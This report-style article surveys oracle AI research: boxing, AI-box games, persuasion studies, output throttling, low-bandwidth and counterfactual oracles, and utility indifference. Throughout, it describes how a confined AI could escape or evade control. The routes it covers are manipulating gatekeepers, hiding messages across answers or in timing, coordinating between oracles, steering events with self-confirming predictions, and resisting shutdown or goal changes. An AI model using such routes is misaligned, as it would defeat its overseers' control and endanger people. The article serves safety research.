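# Oracle AI: limiting what a question-answering system can say and where it can act

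## What an oracle AI is and what the 2012 paper proposed

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. People type in a question, read the answer, and decide for themselves what to do. The idea is also commonly called "AI in a box". According to LessWrong, a forum whose members have argued about oracles for years, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the term "oracle AI".

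In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, colleagues at Oxford, considered whether a superintelligent AI that would be unsafe if it could act freely would be safe if it only answered questions. By superintelligent they meant far better than the best human brains in practically every field. They concluded that an AI limited in this way "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but is still potentially dangerous. Most of the paper is a critical survey of ways to control such a system. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), covers the same ground more briefly and, in places, more bluntly.

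### Why expect danger at all

The question only matters if the free AI would be unsafe, which the 2012 paper took as the likely default, for reasons that do not require a malicious machine. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence, and its top goal turns out to be making paperclips. It resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The factories use up what people need to live, so people die. The entry *Paperclip Maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips are a deliberately dull choice, because hardly anyone would build such a machine and the goal carries none of the emotional charge of curing cancer or winning a war.

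In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. If so, an AI clever enough to take a planet apart need not see the project as pointless. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which an agent can use for any end. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also compared the thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but did not rest the case on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

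Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom carried this separation over into their picture of the machine, which has an intelligence module on one side and a utility function on the other. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible world a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected number:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid a)\, U(w)$$

Here *a* is an action, *w* is a possible world, *P(w | a)* is the probability of that world if the agent takes that action, and *U(w)* is the value the utility function assigns to that world. For an oracle, the available actions are answers. The intelligence module supplies the probabilities and searches through the actions, while only *U* represents the goal. Someone could replace a *U* that counts paperclips with one that counts cured patients without changing how the system makes predictions.

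*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that decision theory assumes this separation. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence is "inherently value-laden". That may well be right about animals, but Bostrom's thesis covers any intelligence that could exist, not only the kinds that evolved. The case for caution also doesn't require the full thesis, because even if intelligence always comes with some values, somebody still has to make sure that they are good ones.

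A strange goal becomes a threat because very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, a claim Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to stop people from changing its goal. The same applies to an oracle with a goal of this kind. Even an oracle that aims only to answer correctly could use more computing power, and most of the world's computers are outside the box.

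### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom contrasts the oracle with two other kinds of powerful AI. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Armstrong considered genies and sovereigns "obviously dangerous", but thought oracles at least "appear more benign". Narrow oracles are already common. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic and only gives answers.

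The boundaries between oracles, genies and sovereigns are not sharp. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes the line between genie and sovereign as a fine one. A genie given the single command "end malaria" might work for years, making decisions that nobody reviews. Each of the three could also more or less do the work of the others. For example, people could ask an oracle for the design of a sovereign and then build it. Bostrom therefore treats the three as different approaches to control, with much the same power in the end. The oracle's advantage over the genie is practical. Anyone who plans to confine a genie tightly might do better to give it less access to the world from the start, and ask it for blueprints instead of actions.

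### The machine the authors assumed

Nobody knew in 2012 how a superintelligent AI would work internally, so Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom made few assumptions about the oracle. They assumed that it runs on a physical substrate of limited extent, so it has a definite location that can be physically isolated. They also assumed that its keepers can shut it down or reset it without damaging it, and that its background knowledge sits in a separate module. The oracle can read this module but cannot change it, and the keepers can connect or disconnect it.

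People can reset the oracle to its starting state after each run, which rules out some plans that require memory from one question to the next. The separate module lets the keepers partly control what the oracle knows while it works on a given problem.

This last assumption fits today's systems least well. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, stores its knowledge and skills in the same billions of numbers, so its operators have no separate store of knowledge to disconnect. A commercial model also doesn't run in just one place, because the company keeps many copies running at once. Armstrong expected some mismatch of this sort. Some control methods might prove impossible depending on the oracle's design, particularly those that give it explicit rules or an explicit utility function, but Armstrong kept them in the survey because the design was unknown.

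### Three families of control

Both papers sort the methods into capability control, motivational control, and checks and balances. Capability control limits what the oracle can do, know or say, most simply by removing anything it could use to manipulate physical objects. Motivational control shapes the oracle's goals. For instance, its designers could build a steep discount rate into its utility function, so that it values later results less and has little reason to start a plan that takes years. Checks and balances leave the oracle's abilities and goals unchanged and try to detect dangerous behaviour early.

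Some made-up numbers show how each kind of method could affect the oracle's choice. Suppose an honest answer is certain to lead to a world that the oracle's utility function scores at 10. A manipulative answer has a one-in-ten chance of getting the oracle released, which scores 1,000, and otherwise leads to a world that scores 0. The manipulative answer has an expected utility of 100, so the oracle prefers it. Capability control reduces the chance of release, which must fall below one in a hundred for the oracle to prefer the honest answer. Motivational control reduces the score the oracle gives to being released. Checks make failed manipulation worse for the oracle, because its keepers will presumably shut it down if they catch it.

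A honeypot is one such check. The keepers leave something of value to the oracle, such as extra computing resources or the answer it is looking for, in a place it has been told not to go, and watch whether it goes there. Armstrong thought this important during an oracle's early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognize the trap and avoid it.

Armstrong expected the largest gains to come from motivational control, because he thought people already have a good idea of how to lock things up and checks are too uncertain to rely on. But as the companion paper notes, a complete solution to the motivation problem would make an AI safe without a box. That leaves partial measures for the oracle. Among these, the authors gave special weight to limits that contain no moral terms, such as a requirement to stay inside a given region of space.

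### Physical confinement

For physical containment, Armstrong suggests putting the oracle in a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio signals, and filling the cage with inert gas or keeping it under vacuum. The oracle would have no manipulators and as little control as possible over any apparatus with moving parts, since moving parts might be a first step towards manufacturing. High explosives could surround the cage, with a gatekeeper willing to set them off, and a concrete bunker could enclose everything. Cautious developers could add as many further layers as they like.

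The security layers should be simple rather than clever. In Armstrong's example, an oracle might conceivably hack a very advanced security lock with a blinking light, but without limbs it could not kick down a wall. The reasoning is familiar from ordinary computer security. An electronic lock changes its state in response to signals, so its designer has to foresee every sequence of signals that could reach it, and a superintelligent opponent may find one the designer missed. Getting through a wall takes physical force rather than signals, and engineers know roughly how much.

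A good box removes the countless physical means of escape that an AI would have with access to a manufacturing base, but the AI can still talk to its handlers. Bostrom had already warned in 2003 that a "fettered superintelligence" on an isolated computer, with only a text interface to the world, might persuade its handlers to release it. The evidence on this point comes from the AI-box experiments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who stood to gain $10 if they kept it in. Armstrong reports that Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five attempts.

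Five games, played for small stakes by people who knew they were playing, are too little evidence to estimate how often a real gatekeeper would give in. But they count against the confident view that nobody could ever be argued into releasing an AI, and Yudkowsky was only human. Without breaching its physical containment, a superintelligent oracle could offer its keepers a world without poverty or disease, give them brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or make itself so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off.

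### The verdict

Armstrong described the survey as "a generally discouraging exercise". Developers should always use the physical measures, but these are not enough to make an oracle safe, and the other methods were insufficient, problematic or in some cases "downright dangerous". The companion paper attributes this to a lack of work so far and expresses the hope that a few good ideas could help a lot. It also claims that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AIs.

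The main argument for that claim is that people with different values could agree on what makes an oracle safe. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want to give an autonomous AI their own values, and would call it safe only if it had them. But they could all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. That description is far shorter than a full account of anybody's values, so there is less to get wrong.

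The argument gives good reason to think that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe free agent. It does not follow that an oracle is strictly safer, because an oracle does what its owner asks, and its owner may be a tyrant. Bostrom's 2014 book raises this difficulty, noting that the order of safety among oracles, genies and sovereigns is less obvious than it seems once dependence on a single human is considered. The 2012 abstract's claim that an oracle "might be safer" is easier to defend.

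Later writers have mostly cited the 2012 paper for its discouraging conclusions. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, cite it for the view that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle gives little guarantee of safety. This is accurate but omits the paper's comparison with the same AI unconfined. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, cite it for the worry that agent-like behaviour can emerge unexpectedly. They propose a "Scientist AI", a question-answering system that its developers would explicitly train not to be an agent.

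The meaning of "oracle" has also shifted a little. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines an oracle as a system that answers questions and has no goals of its own. The 2012 oracle could have any goals but was restricted in what it could do. The two senses may be closer than they sound, though. The 2026 report adds that a language model answering questions in a world that persists from one answer to the next is still an agent, one whose actions consist of text.

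## Limiting what the oracle can say

An oracle in a perfect physical box can still influence the people who read its answers. Its best route out is therefore social engineering, a computer security term for getting past safeguards by manipulating the people who control them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* compares the oracle to a committee of very clever and convincing people who work together perfectly, at high speed, with time to research every reply. Choosing guards of good character would not solve the problem, because an altruist who refused every bribe might still release the oracle if it offered a good enough plan for ending hunger.

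The keepers can respond by limiting what the oracle can say. How strict they need to be depends on how much a clever speaker can achieve with words alone. The evidence on that has improved much since 2012.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two AI-box games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. Each pair talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky offered Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they refused to release the AI, but both released it. He then played three more games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release the AI. He won one and lost two, for a total of three releases in five games, as Armstrong reported.

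After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules, some of which make the AI player's job harder. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and has to persuade the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly. A gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint of a dangerous machine has not lost, although a real AI might well get out that way. Other rules favour the AI player. The gatekeeper has to decide alone and keep talking until the time is up. The AI player also decides the result of any simulated test, so a gatekeeper who asks for a cure for cancer has to accept that the cure works. A real gatekeeper could have a laboratory test the cure and could ask a colleague about the conversation.

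Both players agree never to reveal what they said. Yudkowsky's reason was that sceptics who read a transcript would say the argument wouldn't have worked on them. That is a fair point, but the secrecy also means no one else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers, or whether it would work outside a game. Yudkowsky describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence", and later games have not changed that. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, for instance, reports one more game in which a volunteer let the AI out.

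Two of the three gatekeepers with thousands of dollars to lose refused to release the AI. A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose and so might be firmer. But the players stood to lose money by releasing the AI whatever they came to believe, while a real gatekeeper who became convinced that releasing it would save millions of lives would have a strong reason to do so. Five games are too few to tell which effect is larger.

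### Experiments on persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading AI models with skilled human persuaders. In their main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

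The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, relative to the comparison group.

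| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 13.9 |

The slowed-down AI is the most interesting case for people overseeing an oracle. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and took less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those that made more claims persuaded more. The number of accurate claims predicted success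 less well than the total number of claims, and participants were very poor at noticing which persuaders made things up.

Limiting an AI's output makes it less persuasive, but the slowed-down AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, and Yudkowsky was typing at human speed too. A superintelligent oracle limited to fifty-word messages would presumably choose its words better than today's models do. Keepers who want to rule out persuasion need a much tighter limit.

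The experiments measured average shifts in opinion on public policy, which is different from persuading one trained person to commit one disastrous act. Two results come a little closer to that case. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people researchers could reach again. That decline matters for elections, but it would come too late if a gatekeeper had already let the AI out.

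All of these participants had agreed to talk about a set subject with someone trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without such an agreement. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for their own purposes for twelve weeks, the first four of which were for getting used to it. During the other eight, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

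The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, a change the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The one open conversation moved it 21 points.

Many of the covert chatbot's users never saw it mention basic income, but this can only partly explain why it changed opinions so little. After five weeks, only a third had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, and 40% of users still never saw one. Passing remarks also seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument. On the researchers' more sensitive scale, the covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions are spread). If users who saw no mention did not move at all, the rest moved by about 0.06, a sixth of the 0.36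 that the open conversation achieved.

An oracle that answers only technical questions is in a similar position to the covert chatbot. Its keepers choose the subject, and a question about the strength of an alloy gives it few openings to argue for its own release. This is encouraging, although a superintelligence might find openings that the models in the experiment missed. The keepers would lose this advantage as soon as they asked the oracle whether it was safe, because they would be inviting it to argue openly on the subject where its persuasion is most dangerous.

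### Counting the possible messages

The companion paper proposes letting the oracle answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", a far tighter limit than fifty words. Armstrong calls this throttling the oracle's output, and expects it to make successful social engineering take considerably longer.

The usual measure of such a limit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits, so each of the oracle's answers carries at most

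$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.58 \text{ bits.}$$

The number of possible messages still grows quickly, because every further answer multiplies it by three. Twenty answers allow

$$3^{20} = 3{,}486{,}784{,}401$$

different sequences, or about 3.5 billion. That is enough to spell out any string of six letters, though not any string of seven. By comparison, the slowed-down AI in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues wrote about 350 words in a typical conversation.

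Allowing slightly more detailed answers can let the oracle convey much more information. If its keepers let it state a probability to three decimal places, it can choose from about a thousand values, so one answer carries about 10 bits, as much as six of the three-way answers. Twenty such answers allow about 10⁶⁰ messages. Armstrong points out that a fuller answer may save the keepers some follow-up questions, which reduces the extra risk. For example, finding the same probability with yes-or-no questions that halve the range each time would take about ten questions and give the keepers the same 10 bits.

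These figures are upper limits on what the oracle could communicate if it were free to give any answer, true or false. False answers might reveal what it was doing. A series of "yes" and "no" answers also seems unlikely to persuade anyone to do anything. A message hidden in the pattern would need a reader who knows the code, such as another AI with access to the records. The more realistic worry is that the keepers themselves will assemble a long series of short answers into something, such as a design or a computer program, and then build or run it.

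The keepers also have to count the information carried by everything the oracle controls, including when it answers. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, imagined a hostile AI behind a filter that passes on a single bit. The filter accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and always reports the result after exactly ten minutes. Without that rule, the AI could choose when its answer came out, and an observer with a stopwatch could receive another 9 bits from the timing, since ten minutes contain 600 seconds.

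### Choosing from a permitted list

An oracle's keepers can restrict it to a fixed list of answers, such as "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) generalized this idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* as the low-bandwidth oracle. The keepers draw up a list *L* of answers they consider safe, and the oracle must pick one.

The low-bandwidth design starts from worst-case assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escaping gives it the highest possible reward, and at least one of the things it could say would lead to its escape. If its answers were unrestricted, it would give one that led to its escape. A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers, so it can't escape this way as long as the list contains no such answer. For questions that need more general answers, the keepers could estimate *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit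 anything shorter.

Nobody knows how to estimate *K* for a superintelligence. The persuasion experiments suggest that a few fifty-word messages are already too many, while by common sense a single "yes" is very unlikely to get an oracle released. In between, the keepers have to guess what a much cleverer mind could do with, say, ten words, so very short lists are the only ones anybody could defend with much confidence.

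Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the reward to be episodic. The oracle answers a question, events take their course for a fixed time, the oracle receives its reward, and the episode ends. It cares about nothing that happens afterwards. Their example is a list of companies, with the implicit question of whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward could be

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

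where *o* is the company that the oracle names, |*L*| is the number of companies, and *r(o)* is that company's place in the ranking at the end of the week. With three companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the winner, ½ for the runner-up and 0 for the worst. An oracle that cared about its total reward over many weeks might spread a dangerous message over many answers, each of them harmless. An oracle that cares only about this week has no reason to.

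Predictions of this sort have another weakness, which is that people hear them. If investors trust the oracle, they will buy the shares it names and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer does not change which answer is best. To define this they add a blank answer, ∅, to the list, and require that

$$\arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}\big(R(o') \mid o = \varnothing\big) = \arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}\big(R(o')\big)$$

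The left side is the answer that would earn the highest expected reward if the oracle stayed silent, and the right side is the one that earns the highest expected reward when people hear it and react. If the two match, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as the authors' other design, the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the shares of companies A, B and C would rise by 3%, 2% and 1% without any announcement, and that being named adds half a percentage point. If the oracle names B, B rises by 2.5%, which is still less than A. Only naming A earns the full reward, so the question passes this test. If being named adds five points instead, the question fails. B would rise by 7% if named and C by 6%, both more than A's 3%. All three answers then earn the full reward, so the reward no longer gives the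 oracle any reason to prefer the truth. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask, because the oracle's answer determines what happens instead of predicting it.

### Joining short answers together

Very short lists are safe but convey little information, so keepers will want to combine several answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider keepers who are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the rest. Each oracle chooses from 32 answers, all of which the keepers have judged safe. But the two answers can combine in 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways, and nobody has judged the combinations. If one combination would lead the keepers to release both oracles, each oracle has a reason to supply its half.

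The oracles can do this without talking to each other, as long as each works out what the dangerous message is and expects the other to reach the same conclusion. The remedy is to finish with the first oracle before starting the second. If the keepers can check the first 5 bits separately, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down, so that it has nothing to gain from what the second one says. But half an answer is often impossible to check. The first 5 bits of a 10-bit code, for example, may mean nothing without the other 5.

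Christiano had tried to get around the limit differently, by giving the AI no choice about what a long answer contained. A program can check whether a mathematical proof is valid, for example, but a valid proof can be written in many ways, and a hostile AI could pick one that also contains a threat or harmful code. Christiano's filter therefore checks whatever the AI submits and reports only whether it is a valid proof, without showing it to anyone.

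The keepers then rebuild a proof from these reports. They ask one AI for a proof 1 bit long, a new AI for a proof of 2 bits, and so on until one succeeds. Next they ask whether any proof of that length begins with 0. If none does, the first bit must be 1. They work out each later bit the same way, and end up with the shortest proof or, if several are equally short, the one that comes first in order. This takes an enormous number of questions, but Christiano estimated that a cleverer version would need only about 80 for a proof of length one trillion. The keepers would receive a very long message, and the AIs would not have chosen any of it.

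The scheme depends on the AIs' honesty when the report is "no". They can't fake a "yes", because the filter checks the proof, but any of them can find a proof and withhold it. If they withhold all the short proofs, the keepers will move on to longer ones, until they reach one that contains whatever the AIs want. Christiano proposed punishing every AI that failed to produce a proof, severely enough to outweigh anything it could gain later. Readers objected that the AIs might still cooperate, each accepting its punishment in the expectation that a later AI would escape and make it worthwhile. Christiano agreed and added a note to the article saying "This scheme doesn't work at all."

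Both failures have the same cause. Limiting the length of each answer protects the keepers only if the oracle giving that answer doesn't care what other answers will add to it.

### Resets and virtual worlds

The companion paper lists further ways to restrict what the oracle knows. Armstrong considers the most useful to be a reset after each run, which wipes the oracle's memory of earlier questions, but he claims only that resets prevent certain kinds of long-term plan.

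That caution is sensible, because a reset doesn't stop a plan that fits into one answer. It also clears only the oracle's memory, and the keepers still remember earlier answers and use them in their next questions. Someone who asks an oracle to improve a half-finished engine reveals a good deal about what earlier runs produced. And since every run starts from the same state, an oracle can predict the other runs' answers fairly well from what it would answer itself, as the pair with 5 bits each could. Resets make it harder for the oracle to continue a plan across runs, and they work best with an episodic reward, which removes its reason to continue one.

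The next most useful method is what the companion paper calls fake levels of reality. The keepers run the oracle on a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, and run that inside another virtual machine, and so on. An oracle that breaks out of the innermost one is still inside another imitation, and may not be able to tell when it has reached the real world. Armstrong thought this useful for a highly technical oracle asked highly technical questions.

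The restriction makes sense because of what the oracle can learn from a question. A question about the strength of an alloy would be much the same in any world with our physics, so it reveals little about who is asking. But to give useful advice on stopping a bank run, the oracle has to know about money, laws, and how frightened people behave in the real society. From that, it can work out a lot about the real world and the people who have confined it.

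Restricting the oracle's input comes last in the companion paper's ranking, for much the same reason. Armstrong explained the problem using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. An ideal reasoner would consider every program that could have produced the data and give more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can do this exactly, but a superintelligence would come much closer than people do, so it would learn more from each question than its keepers knew the question contained. The keepers could not measure how much extra information they had given it, and might never find out that they had given it any.

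### Steering with permitted answers

Even if throttling works as intended, it limits how much the oracle says but not the effects of its answers. The companion paper acknowledges that an oracle confined to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" could still use the content of its answers to push human development in certain directions.

Even a one-bit answer can let an oracle influence events. Suppose a government asks a trusted oracle whether a particular bank will fail within a month, and publishes the reply. If the oracle says "no", depositors leave their money in and the bank survives. If it says "yes", they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Either answer would come true, so checking it against events would not reveal anything wrong. An oracle with an interest in the outcome could give whichever answer led to the result it preferred.

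*Contest* (2019), in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, described a low-bandwidth oracle's answer as "a self-confirming prediction". Its argument for safety was that a short list of possible answers leaves little room for manipulation. A short list does limit manipulation through clever wording, but the damage a choice can do depends on how different the options are, and even two options can differ enormously. In one of *Contest*'s own examples, the oracle recommends one of a million research projects for funding. The answer carries about 20 bits, four times the limit in the two-oracle example. The oracle only names a project, so it can't give an argument, but it may be choosing which technology people develop first.

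A reader of the contest described a more sinister version. The keepers offer the oracle several courses of action and ask which will turn out best. Unknown to them, a hostile AI is about to emerge somewhere else, and one of the courses would stop it. If the hostile AI wins, it can set the oracle's reward to the maximum, so the oracle recommends a different course. It does this without arguing for its release or hiding a message in its answer, and a reset would make no difference because the scheme takes only one question.

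The keepers could try to remove such options when they draw up the list, but they would have to judge both whether the words are safe to read and what the world would be like after people followed each piece of advice. This is easy for a question about which of two spellings is correct, but for the questions people would want a superintelligent oracle to answer, it may be as hard as answering them without one.

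## Removing the oracle's interest in what its answers cause

Even with limits on the length and wording of its answers, an oracle can pick whichever permitted answer leads to the world it prefers. It would have no reason to do so if it didn't care what its answers caused. People new to this problem often suggest building an oracle with no goals at all, since it only has to answer questions.

### Whether answering requires goals

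Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) argues that an oracle without goals could not work. The example is someone who hears "What time is it?", glances at a watch and says "7:30". The person wanted to answer, even though answering doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. Most of the work needed to answer was done long before the question, when the person learned as an infant to turn their head and later bought a watch that somebody had designed to be easy to read.

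A superintelligent oracle must decide for itself what information to gather, which methods to try, how to improve its own code, and which reply to give. Nearly every arrangement of a computer's memory would produce nonsense, so a machine that reliably gives brilliant answers is hitting a tiny target. Yudkowsky measures the power of an optimisation process by how small a target it can hit, and considers any process this powerful dangerous unless it shares our values. For instance, an oracle that aimed to answer as many questions as possible might fill the universe with tiny users asking easy questions.

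The argument shows that an oracle must search hard for good answers, but that doesn't mean it must care what happens after it gives them. A program that factors a large number also searches hard, and nothing it could do to the outside world would make wrong factors right. Questions about the future are more dangerous in this respect. An oracle that forecasts a share price can succeed by working out where the price is going or by moving the price to match its forecast. The proposals below are meant to keep the search for good answers while removing any reward for changing the world.

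If designers succeed in removing an oracle's interest in what its answers cause, Yudkowsky's argument suggests that the oracle will also have no reason to warn its keepers when following an answer would destroy something they value.

### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a way to make an agent stop caring about one event without changing its other preferences. In its motivating example, a guard is ready to set off explosives that would destroy an AI if it turned against people. An ordinary AI would first take control of the explosives. An AI that didn't care whether they went off would leave them alone, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

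Let *X* be a random event with two outcomes, 0 and 1. The designers leave the agent's utilities unchanged in worlds where *X* = 0 and shift them in worlds where *X* = 1 until the average utility is the same in both cases. Armstrong's first version used a single shift for all the worlds where *X* = 1. Bostrom found a flaw in it, which Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* explains with four equally likely worlds. This report presents them as two possible histories, A and B, each with the two outcomes of *X*.

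| History | *X* | Original utility | After a single shift | After a separate shift for each history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The original averages are 1 for *X* = 0 and 0 for *X* = 1, so the single shift adds 1 to both worlds where *X* = 1. The agent is then indifferent only as long as it doesn't know which history it is in. If it learns that it is in A, it prefers *X* = 0, by 2 to 1. Armstrong's corrected version makes a separate shift for each history:

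$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) \quad \text{if } X = 1$$

Here *u* is the original utility function, *v* is the new one and *ω* is a world. *E* is the set of worlds that share a history up to *X*, and *U(E₁)* and *U(E₀)* are the average utilities of the worlds in *E* where *X* is 1 and where *X* is 0. Armstrong proved that an agent maximising *v* makes the same decisions before *X* whatever the probability of each outcome. Within any history, both outcomes have the same average utility under *v*, so the agent gains nothing by making either more likely.

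Armstrong suggested sending each of an oracle's answers through a quantum process that has a tiny chance of deleting it (*X* = 0) and otherwise lets people read it (*X* = 1). With the adjusted utility function, the oracle chooses its answers as if it were certain that nobody would read them, even though it knows that somebody almost certainly will. A reader of *AI indifference through utility manipulation* pointed out that the designers could get the same behaviour by making the oracle believe that its answers are always deleted. Armstrong preferred to change the utilities, because an oracle with that false belief would see something it considered impossible every time somebody read an answer.

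The process should be quantum so that its probabilities stay fixed. If the oracle could work out in advance that the deletion would fail, *U(E₀)* would be an average over impossible worlds, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

Another reader thought that an indifferent agent could exploit the adjustment by buying a lottery ticket and arranging for someone to kill it if it lost. It would then survive only in worlds where it had won, so the adjustment should make dying as good as winning. Armstrong replied that the formula compares only worlds with the same history up to the quantum event, and the lottery draw comes before that event. A losing agent that dies therefore gets the utility of a losing agent that lives. The reader accepted this.

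A harder objection from the same discussion is that the method needs a utility function that somebody can find and edit. Readers doubted that a powerful AI would keep its goals in a separate piece of code, and added that anyone who understood the goals well enough to edit them could simply check whether they were good. Armstrong reasonably replied that people can know exactly what a rule says without being able to foresee how a superintelligence would act on it. But the doubt about separate code has held up well, because nobody can point to the part of a large language model that contains its utility function. Armstrong also warned that an AI that rewrites itself might keep the adjustment and still undermine it, for example by placing more value on turning against people in worlds where *X* never happens.

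Making an oracle indifferent to what its answers cause removes its reason to manipulate its readers but gives it no reason to tell them the truth.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke supply that reason by rewarding the oracle for accuracy, but only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose its keepers ask for the value of some quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers *o*. A random device then decides whether an erasure, *E*, takes place. Usually it doesn't. In that case the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. On the rare occasions when an erasure does happen, nobody ever sees *o*. An automatic system stores it, waits until the profit is known, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. The reward is therefore

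$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where *I_E* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a scoring rule. An answer that would talk the keepers into releasing the oracle earns it nothing, because they read it only when the reward is already fixed at 0.

The scoring rule has to make honesty the best policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a standard family of such rules, called proper scoring rules:

$$S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F - o)\,g'(o)$$

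Here *g* is any smooth curve that bends upwards throughout, and *g′* is its slope. The right side is the height, at *F*, of the tangent to the curve at *o*. The oracle doesn't know *F* in advance, but its average score is the height of that tangent at the expected value of *F*. The curve lies above each tangent except where they touch, so the average score is highest when the tangent touches the curve at the expected value. The oracle achieves this by naming that value.

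With *g(o)* = *o*², the rule becomes

$$S_g(F, o) = 2Fo - o^2 = F^2 - (F - o)^2$$

The oracle can't change *F*² during an erasure, so it tries to minimize the squared error. If the profit *F* is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the oracle scores 36 on average for answering 6, 35 for answering 5, and 32 for answering 8.

Adding the erasure gives an expected reward of

$$\mathbb{E}(R) = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\big(S(F, o) \mid E\big)$$

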